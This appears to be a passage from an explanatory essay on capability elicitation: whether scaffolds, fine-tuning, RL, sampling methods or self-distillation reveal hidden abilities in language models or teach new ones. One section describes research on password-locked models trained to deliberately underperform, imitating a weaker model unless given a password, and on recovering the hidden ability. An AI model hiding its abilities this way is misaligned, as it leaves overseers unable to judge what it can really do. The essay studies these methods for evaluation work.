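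Even on this view, the weakness may not last. The author expected unusually fast progress in pretraining during 2026 and thought taste might improve quickly as a result. If this explanation is right, progress on open-ended work should come more from new base models than from better ways of using old ones.

### How much a better scaffold adds

If models had a lot of hidden ability, we might expect the companies that sell coding agents to have found some of it, since they put so much work into their scaffolds. METR checked this because people kept telling it that its simple scaffolds must understate what models can do.

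METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by Nikola Jurkovic, compares the two best-known commercial scaffolds with METR's own. In ReAct, the simpler of METR's scaffolds, the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, the other, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals before the agent carries out the best one. Claude Code and Codex have much longer instructions, and their makers have tuned them for their own models.

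Jurkovic ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on METR's tasks. He recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results to see whether any difference could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In case Claude Code needed a larger budget, Jurkovic raised it from 8 million tokens to 32 million, but the horizon barely changed.

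Most of the errors he saw in the transcripts were lapses of judgement. In one run Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway. In a task with a limited number of queries, it several times used up most of them in a script that did not print the answers. GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user.

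Commercial scaffolds are designed for users who check on the work, whereas agents do METR's tasks unsupervised. Jurkovic thinks small changes, such as telling agents not to give up early, could improve the results moderately. Those who see little overhang also point to METR's earlier efforts to improve its own scaffolds, which helped less than waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training would have.

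Redwood's author, by contrast, now sees more under-elicitation on very large tasks than before, after watching agents work under different scaffolds. Basic scaffolds are not enough for these tasks, and fairly straightforward improvements should make models considerably more useful than they are in ordinary public use. A task is very large, roughly, if it would fill at least a third of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. An agent doing such a task has to divide up the work, keep records and write instructions for other agents.

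These findings are compatible, because most of METR's tasks are much shorter than the projects in Redwood's trials. The author thinks that better scaffolds might make a moderately big difference even on METR's tasks, but that most of the twentyfold gap comes from the kinds of task and from real limits on the models' abilities. The shift therefore weakens the case for little hidden ability on projects lasting months, but leaves it mostly intact on work lasting hours.

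### Code that passes its tests and fails review

Even success on checkable tasks can be less than it seems. The LessWrong post on benchmarking real work argued this from a general impression, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) provides some numbers.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model proposes a change to the code (a pull request, or PR), and a program runs tests on it. METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

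Maintainers disagree about which changes to accept, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

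Some rejected changes broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The automatic tests checked only whether the code did certain things, while the maintainers also judged whether it was good code, which is closer to an open-ended question. $R$ in the ceiling argument is therefore lower than benchmark scores suggest, and so is the most that elicitation could add to messy work.

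But the study gave the models a single attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually get to revise their work after a review. METR says it has not shown a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems with quality and style. The study shows that the models' default work was worse than their scores suggested, which both sides can accept.

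METR's data offer only weak support for the idea that models' judgement improves more slowly than their test performance. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points and the standard error rose to 12.1. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, so this kind of judgement can improve quickly between models.

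### The October 2026 mathematics release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers with results on 372 open problems, all from a model it had not made public. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. A computer had checked complete proofs for 42% of the 372. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

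According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single agent had produced almost all of the results from a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average computation was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In July, the company's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture had called for a team of agents. If one agent with one prompt can now make progress on hundreds of problems, a better model seems to have mattered more than clever ways of using it.

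Someone would have to run an older model on the same 4,000 problems to confirm that. A single prompt can also contain a lot of elicitation, as the July one did. OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten of the October proofs.

The most famous results took more than the standard method. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain strip where mathematicians had never ruled them out. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI obtained this result by a different procedure, and infer that it took much more computation. A month earlier, OpenAI had used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In its October announcement, OpenAI refers readers to that work for information about the model, so the same model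 probably produced both results. On the hardest problems, then, much heavier elicitation still seems to have produced results that a single agent would have missed.

The release's implications outside mathematics are also unclear. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complains that OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the model's design or training. He writes that the system might be a step towards general intelligence, or might depend on synthetic data and automatic proof checking in a way that would not work elsewhere. If it depends on proof checking, it would be another case of models doing best where their answers can be checked.

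"A better model" can mean a stronger pretrained base model or better post-training of an existing one, and OpenAI may have done either. DeepSeek's large gain on AIME came from better post-training. The October release counts against the idea that users could have got these proofs out of earlier public models with better prompts, but it doesn't show whether a base model already had the ability before OpenAI's post-training began.

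## Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

If DeepSeek's base model already had most of the mathematical ability it showed after RL, today's models may also have hidden abilities in areas where nobody has trained them. If RL built the ability, a similar gain in another area will need its own training tasks, scoring and computation.

Scores from before and after can't show whether fine-tuning taught an ability or revealed it, because a model that lacks the ability and a model that has it but doesn't show it can get the same scores both times. Researchers have instead hidden abilities in models to see what brings them back, measured how much information training has to add, and checked whether the model ever succeeds before fine-tuning if it gets enough attempts.

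### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

A method for finding hidden abilities is hard to test when nobody knows which hidden abilities a model has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities they knew the models had. They fine-tuned models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password.

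By their definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, it's reasonable to ask a model to translate French like a professional translator, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

In the coding experiment, the experimenters trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights to imitate the much smaller Pythia-1B whenever the password was missing, then fine-tuned it on good solutions written by GPT-4. A single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and mathematics. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution.

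Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. But demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, didn't restore the locked model's full ability, however many the experimenters used, although they did raise its performance above Llama 7B's own. This is a problem for open-ended work, where the best demonstrations available may not be very good.

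Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training with rewards and no demonstrations. In one method they ran 50 rounds, each time sampling 640 answers and fine-tuning the model on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and to explain bugs in it. It did much worse in mathematics, because Pythia-1B is so weak there that a model imitating it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

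*The Elicitation Game* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) made the hidden abilities harder to recover by locking some models with circuit-breaking, training that disrupts the internal signals behind a chosen type of output. It also tested ordinary password-locked models. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of model, but activation steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can do it.

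An ability that someone hid on purpose may differ from one that a model has never expressed. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this objection themselves. A locked model may contain little more than a switch that checks for the password. It was also recently trained on the strong behaviour, which may make that behaviour unusually easy to elicit. Even its weak behaviour came from a model that had learned to imitate the strong one, which gave RL a useful starting point.

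To test part of this objection, they trained small models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to four numbers. They locked some from the start of training and others only later, by fine-tuning. Unlocking the models that were locked from the start took two to four times as many demonstrations, but the number was still small.

Even the models locked from the start had seen complete, correct answers next to the password. For an ability that a model has never expressed, the training data may contain no such answers. A language model might have learned many of the parts of good research judgement even if no training text combined them. Experiments with planted abilities show that fine-tuning is good at finding a complete skill, but they can't show how many complete skills are hidden in ordinary models.

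### How much training has to add

If a model already has an ability, training should need to add only a little information to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) tested this by limiting how many weights training could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights closed 95% of it.

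A hundred weights at 32 bits each can store at most 3,200 bits, as much as 400 characters of plain text. That might be enough to select which of its abilities a model uses, but it is hardly enough to teach it algebra.

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports a similar result for reasoning. Training a small add-on while the model's own weights stayed frozen recovered 73% to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. The add-on had about 0.03% as many weights as full fine-tuning would change. For a model with 10 billion weights, that is still 3 million, which leaves much more room for teaching a new ability.

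Some of the gap in such experiments may have little to do with ability, because a pretrained model can lose marks by putting its answer in the wrong place or continuing to write after it. Training a hundred weights could plausibly be enough to correct these formatting errors. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short runs of RL mainly taught a model to format its answers, while a further 2,000 steps brought modest gains in reasoning.

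Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a more direct measure. Imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model. Alice has a list of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends the answers one at a time in a code based on the model's predictions, so that an expected answer takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. After each answer, both of them train their copies on it. The excess description length (EDL) is the number of bits Alice sends, minus the number she would have needed for the same quantity of new answers if both copies had been fully trained from the start:

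$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i = -\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the $i$-th correct answer just before training on it. $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss per answer on new questions.

Suppose two models answer questions with four options. At first both guess at random, so their loss is 2 bits per answer. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, both have a loss of 0.2 bits per answer.

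- The first model catches on after five examples. Alice sends 5 × 2 + 995 × 0.2 = 209 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 leaves an EDL of 9 bits.
- The second model improves steadily, so its answers cost 1.1 bits on average. Alice sends 1,100 bits, and the EDL is 900.

Their accuracy could be the same before and after training, yet the second model had to absorb a hundred times as much. The two also differ in how EDL per example changes with the amount of training data:

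| Training examples | Catches on after five | Improves steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 100 | 0.09 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.009 bits | 0.9 bits |

Donoway and colleagues distinguish revealing an ability from teaching it by how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. They say it falls when training reveals an ability but can rise at first when training teaches one, because early examples don't yet help much with new questions.

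They also report that, in experiments on real models, training only a few weights starts to work worse than full fine-tuning when each weight has to absorb too much information. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight for abilities the model already had, and more than 1 bit for new ones. In another experiment, they first taught models a skill that a later task needed, such as multiplication. Fine-tuning on the later task then needed 10 to 100 times less information, and it changed from looking like teaching an ability to looking like revealing one. This is better evidence than a comparison between different tasks, because the experimenters added the missing ability themselves.

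But a low EDL doesn't prove that the model had the ability before fine-tuning. If the answer to every question were the same unlisted ten-digit phone number, the model would need to learn only about 33 bits, which it could do from an example or two. The curve would look as if fine-tuning had revealed an ability, although no prompt could have produced the number. EDL measures how much a model still has to learn, and that can be very little even for a new ability if only a small piece is missing.

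The measure also depends on the training method. So far it covers only fine-tuning on examples with known answers, so it can't yet be applied to the RL used to train reasoning models. Using it on research judgement would be hard, because someone would first have to supply a large set of answers that people trust.

### What a base model can do with many attempts

For RL, researchers mostly use pass@k, the chance of success within $k$ attempts. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the standard estimate is

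$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ are all failures. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and gets two right. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning (RL). The RL versions did much better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all among those 23.

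The gap opened as training went on. These are the results on mathematics problems that the researchers had kept out of training:

| RL steps | Correct with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but that the models lost some of their rarer ones. This is probably because RL rewards whatever already works in the model's own attempts. As those approaches become more common, unusual ones become rarer, including some that were the model's only way to solve a particular problem. By contrast, a model distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts.

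*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tested a small base model on 29 school-level word problems that it got right only after RL. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved each one at least once. But it already averaged 23.5% with a single attempt, so these problems were never far beyond its ability.

### Getting the gain without training

If RL only makes a model's most likely answers more likely, it should be possible to do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They draw each complete answer $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is its probability under the base model. They usually set $\alpha = 4$, so an answer that is twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

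The usual way to make a model less random is to lower its temperature, which sharpens its choice of each token separately. Power sampling instead sharpens the distribution over whole solutions. Suppose a solution can start in two ways. The first leads to one continuation, with a total probability of 45%, and the second leads to either of two continuations, at 27.5% each. With $\alpha = 2$, low temperature weights the two starts by 0.45² = 0.20 and 0.55² = 0.30, so it favours the second. Power sampling weights them by 0.45² = 0.20 and 0.275² + 0.275² = 0.15, so it favours the first. It favours a step that leads to one likely solution over a step that leads to several less likely ones.

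Karan and Du approximate the distribution because there are too many possible answers to list. Their program generates part of an answer, picks a random point in it, and has the model rewrite everything from there. It then keeps either the old or the new version, favouring the one to which the base model assigns a higher probability. After several rewrites, the program extends the answer and repeats the process, without ever checking whether the answer is correct.

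On MATH500, a set of competition problems, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for RL. On short programming problems, the model reached 57.3% with this method, slightly above the 53.7% reached by the version trained with RL on mathematics. The method used almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but *Power-SMC* (2026) has since made it 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

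Lowering the temperature alone raised the base model's MATH500 score from 49.6% to 69.0%, so more than three-quarters of the gain came from a setting that any user can change. This strengthens the case for hidden ability, but it also means that the original score badly understated what the base model could do.

The method did not work as well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AIME with the base model Qwen3-4B. On the 2024 exams it scored 9.6%, less than the 16.7% the model got by always taking its most likely next token. The RL version scored 23.1%. The sampler caused some of the shortfall, because the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. The model might still have the ability, but making its likely answers more likely did not bring it out.

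To find where RL made the difference, Zhang and colleagues then ran the base model and the RL version side by side. They used the RL version's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and the base model's token everywhere else. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the RL version, but accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from RL.

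Part of the gain came from a trivial change to the opening word. The RL version nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model start that way recovered 35% of the gain by itself. The RL version's later tokens mattered more, and the base model's most likely tokens at the same points were much less useful.

This result partly supports both views. The base model wrote 96% of each solution, so it could carry out most of the steps. But the responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the RL version made roughly 250 choices in each, and every choice affected what the base model wrote next. In this experiment, the base model seems to have lacked judgement about what to try next more than the skill to carry it out.

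### Problems that only the trained model solved

Other researchers have looked for problems that a model can solve after RL but not before, even with many attempts. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that RL can make such problems solvable if training runs long enough. According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they reported problems that became solvable only after prolonged training. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much longer training would change their result, so both findings may be right.

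Because it is hard to know what a commercial model learned in pretraining, Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small model themselves, on puzzles with strings of letters. Each puzzle has rules for replacing a group of letters with a single letter, and the goal is to reduce a long string to one letter. The pretraining examples applied one rule at a time, but the hard puzzles were too long to solve that way within the 256-token limit.

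On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test puzzles in 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve puzzles at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model could turn "bae" straight into "a". The researchers could check every step against the rules, so they know these shortcuts were valid and not lucky errors.

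They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and puzzles about simplifying logic circuits. Before RL, the model rarely solved circuits that were too long for the token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also applied a shortcut that training had never required, correctly on seven of nine circuits.

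The token limit matters a lot here because the model could already apply the individual rules before RL, and with more room it might have solved many of these puzzles step by step. RL taught it shortcuts that made long solutions fit within the limit. This is a real gain, but a narrower one than learning to solve a problem it had no way to approach. The small model never reliably learned the shortcuts when its pretraining examples contained few sequences of reductions.

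*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from agents. It used RL to train a model to answer questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, such as finding the nationality of a film's director. Of 100 such questions, the RL-trained model solved five that the base model had failed in 64 attempts, and failed one that the base model had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

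The comparison with fine-tuning on demonstrations is more convincing. Both methods used the same 200 training problems, but after RL the model solved nine questions that it did not solve after fine-tuning, while the reverse was true of only one. After fine-tuning, the model solved four fewer questions than before. A test that relies on fine-tuning could therefore miss some hidden abilities.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger gain for another search agent, which did better with two attempts after RL than its base model did with sixteen. But sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model lacked the ability. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the RL method, and its model solved three problems from AIME 2025 that neither the base model nor a model with standard RL solved. Three problems are not many, but they suggest that the narrowing Yue and colleagues found may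 come from the usual RL methods rather than from RL itself.

Training on a small number of a teacher's solutions can also change the result. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of training. In each round, they picked 20 problems that the model could barely solve or not solve at all, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then used RL. The share of problems the models solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, but fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RL.

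Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that the models moved beyond what their base models could do. But Greenblatt and colleagues found that even one demonstration can unlock an ability a model already has. Judged by how often the base models succeeded, Cai's models learned something new, but they needed so few demonstrations that the training could have revealed an existing ability instead.

### When a success is luck

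A model can also reach a correct answer by chance. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out, the expected value of pass@k for that problem is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model has any chance above zero of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random, without doing any mathematics, would be right on average once in 1,000 attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, it would answer about 23% of the exam's problems correctly at least once, and with 1,024 attempts about 64%.

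For this reason, *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that success at very large $k$ mixes ability with chance. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using 2 to 32 attempts, because with more, flawed reasoning is too likely to reach the right answer by chance.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model's rarest successes were lucky guesses by reading its reasoning. In a set of school-level problems, there were 25 that the base model solved in less than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. For AIME, they first removed the problems that were easy to guess. Of the seven hardest remaining problems that the base model solved, five had a sound solution and one was unclear. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.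 Guessing therefore does not explain their result, although the AIME check covers only seven problems.

Failure in many attempts is not conclusive either. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. In principle, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so "the base model cannot solve this problem" only means that it did not solve it in the number of attempts allowed.

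A sound solution may be useless if it appears once in 1,000 attempts and no checker can identify it. For open-ended work such as writing research proposals, training that raised the success rate from 0.1% to 50% would therefore account for nearly all of the model's practical value, even if the base model could already have written every good proposal.

Power sampling doesn't need a checker, so it can be used to look for hidden ability in open-ended work. Karan and Du tried it on AlpacaEval's general requests, where another model judges the answers. The win rate of Qwen2.5-7B against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 7.1% to 8.6%, compared with 7.6% after RL on mathematics. That gain is small, and there is little reason to expect a large one for research judgement. Power sampling finds answers to which the base model assigns high probability, and the most probable research idea is likely to be conventional.

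## Distillation: training a model on its own better answers

More attempts, a filter or a better way of sampling can all improve a model's answers, but the user has to pay for that help on every question. Distillation can make the gain permanent. The general loop has four steps:

1. Give the model extra help, such as more attempts, a hint or a reference document.
2. Collect the better answers it produces with that help.
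3. Train the model to produce such answers without the help.
4. Repeat with the improved model.

If the loop works without an outside check on the answers, it could draw out hidden ability on open-ended tasks too. But the collected answers have to be better than the model's usual ones, and how far the loop can go depends mostly on what makes them better.

### From AlphaZero to iterated amplification

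The loop's best-known success is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that a search then uses the network to explore what might follow each move, concentrating on the moves that seem to lead to the best positions. If the network's estimates are accurate enough, the search picks better moves than the network first suggested. Training then brings the network's suggestions closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results, so the next search starts from a better network.

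*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, starting with only the rules of chess, won 28 of 100 games against the chess program Stockfish and drew the other 72. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Researchers call this method expert iteration. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the search as an expert and the network as an apprentice that learns to imitate it. According to *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), how fast the apprentice improves depends on how much better the expert is and how closely the apprentice matches it. The expert's lead limits how much the apprentice can improve in a single round.

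Most useful work has no final score to learn from. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed iterated amplification for such work, replacing the search with a person assisted by several copies of the model. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) points out that researchers could test candidate versions of the amplifying step immediately by building them into AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor.

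*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the full scheme. A person breaks a question into smaller ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. At first the model's answers are random, so it can learn only what the person can answer alone. Once it has learned that, the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions.

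One of the test tasks shows why this can work. A rule sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and the task is to find where a number ends up after many applications of the rule. If a model can apply the rule once, asking it twice in a row gives the result of two applications. Once it has learned to do two in one step, asking it twice gives the result of four. After six such rounds, it can do 64 in one step without anyone having supplied answers along the way.

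On five toy tasks of this kind, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It also needed far less expert help, with tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question down instead of tens of millions of correct answers. A hand-written program took the person's place, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show that people can break down interesting real-world questions this way.

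### Strengthening what the model already leans towards

The simplest form of extra help is a vote. Suppose a model has to choose between two answers and picks the right one with probability $p = 0.6$. If it tries five times independently, the majority is right whenever at least three of the tries are:

$$p' = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k} \approx 0.68$$

Now suppose training makes a single try as accurate as the vote. The model is then right 68% of the time on a single try, and a new vote among five tries is right 81% of the time. If the model had started at 40%, the same process would have made it less accurate.

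| Rounds | Model starts at 60% | Model starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

The loop strengthens whichever answer the model already leans towards, and never moves its accuracy on a question from one side of 50% to the other. The average score can still rise. If a model is right 60% of the time on each of 70 questions and 40% of the time on each of 30 others, its average is 54%, and repeated rounds take it towards 70%. But the original model could already score close to 70% if it answered each question a great many times and its most common answer was used. The loop lets the model approach that score with one answer per question, but doesn't add to its ability.

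He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved a similar result for RL that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer. If training on one round of votes ran to completion, the new probability $p'$ would satisfy

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the training holds the model to its previous behaviour. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, whether or not that answer is right.

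They also trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, this time rewarding confidence instead of agreement. On 22 problems, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Surprisingly, training on six problems where the model was mostly rewarded for wrong answers still corrected its answers to two other problems. Making a model more confident on some problems can improve its answers to others, provided that it already leans toward the correct answers to those.

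On a large set of problems, majority-vote training at first did as well as training on the correct answers. Then, within about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), leaving out the questions on which the majority was wrong kept training stable, but that requires knowing the right answers.

Some models trained this way end up giving the same answer to every problem. The two-answer example can't explain this because it treats each problem alone. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, extends the example to many problems that each have their own weights but also share some. The shared weights might encode something like a preference for short answers. Adding problems gives each one a smaller share of the training but doesn't weaken their combined effect on the shared weights, so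 a shared preference has time to take over before the model settles on separate answers. This fits a finding by He and colleagues that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but went wrong with 512 or more. When Ding removed the shared direction from a small model, it no longer ended up giving the same answer to every problem.

### Showing the teacher something the student cannot see

The vote has a low ceiling because the teacher knows nothing that the student doesn't. Many methods therefore show the teacher privileged context, such as a worked solution, and have the student learn from it without seeing it. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

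$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t} \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \text{stopgrad}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}))\big).$$

- $x$ is the question, and $y$ is an answer that the student has written.
- $t$ counts the tokens of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$.
- $c$ is the privileged context.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the list of probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token. This is the student.
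- $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})$ is the same list when the prompt also contains $c$. This is the teacher.
- "stopgrad" tells the training algorithm to treat the teacher's probabilities as fixed, so that the student moves towards the teacher and not the other way round.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities $P$ and $Q$ over tokens $v$,

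$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log_2 \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the student gives each a probability of 50% and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. It falls to zero when the student matches the teacher. The student therefore gets a correction at every token, whereas the RL that DeepSeek used gives one score for a whole answer.

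Methods differ mainly in their choice of $c$. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) compares one method that shows the teacher the correct answer, one that adds new material for the model to learn, and one that uses feedback such as error messages.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show the teacher an expert's demonstration. They tested the idea on a task where the model has to choose the right software tool for a request. Without a demonstration, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time. With one for the same request, it succeeded every time, and the reasoning was sound in all 50 cases that the researchers read. They also show that this kind of training amounts to RL with a reward of

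$$r(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

which is positive when the demonstration makes an answer more likely. No one has to write a separate scoring rule.

But a gain from this training doesn't by itself show that the model had a hidden ability. In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after the model's training data ended. A model that learns about those disasters has acquired new knowledge, even though its teacher was a copy of itself. We need to know what information the teacher was given to tell whether self-distillation revealed an ability or taught one.

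### Where the improvement comes from

*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple, 2026) is the clearest case in which the teacher had no new information. The researchers had Qwen3-30B-Instruct write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs, but did not check whether the programs worked, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 42.4% to 55.3% with one attempt per problem. On the hard problems, the share it solved within five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%.

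The model improved because the researchers changed the temperature and excluded unlikely tokens when they generated its training examples. They call a point in a program a lock if only one token makes sense there, and a fork if several approaches are reasonable, such as a loop or a function that calls itself. A low temperature prevents mistakes at locks but makes the model try the same approach every time, while a high temperature produces varied approaches but more mistakes at locks. Excluding unlikely tokens leaves one choice at a lock and several at a fork, and a model trained on the results learns to treat the two differently.

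Small changes in accuracy at locks can matter a great deal. If a program has 100 locks and the model is right 99% of the time at each, it gets all 100 right 37% of the time. At 99.5%, that rises to 61%.

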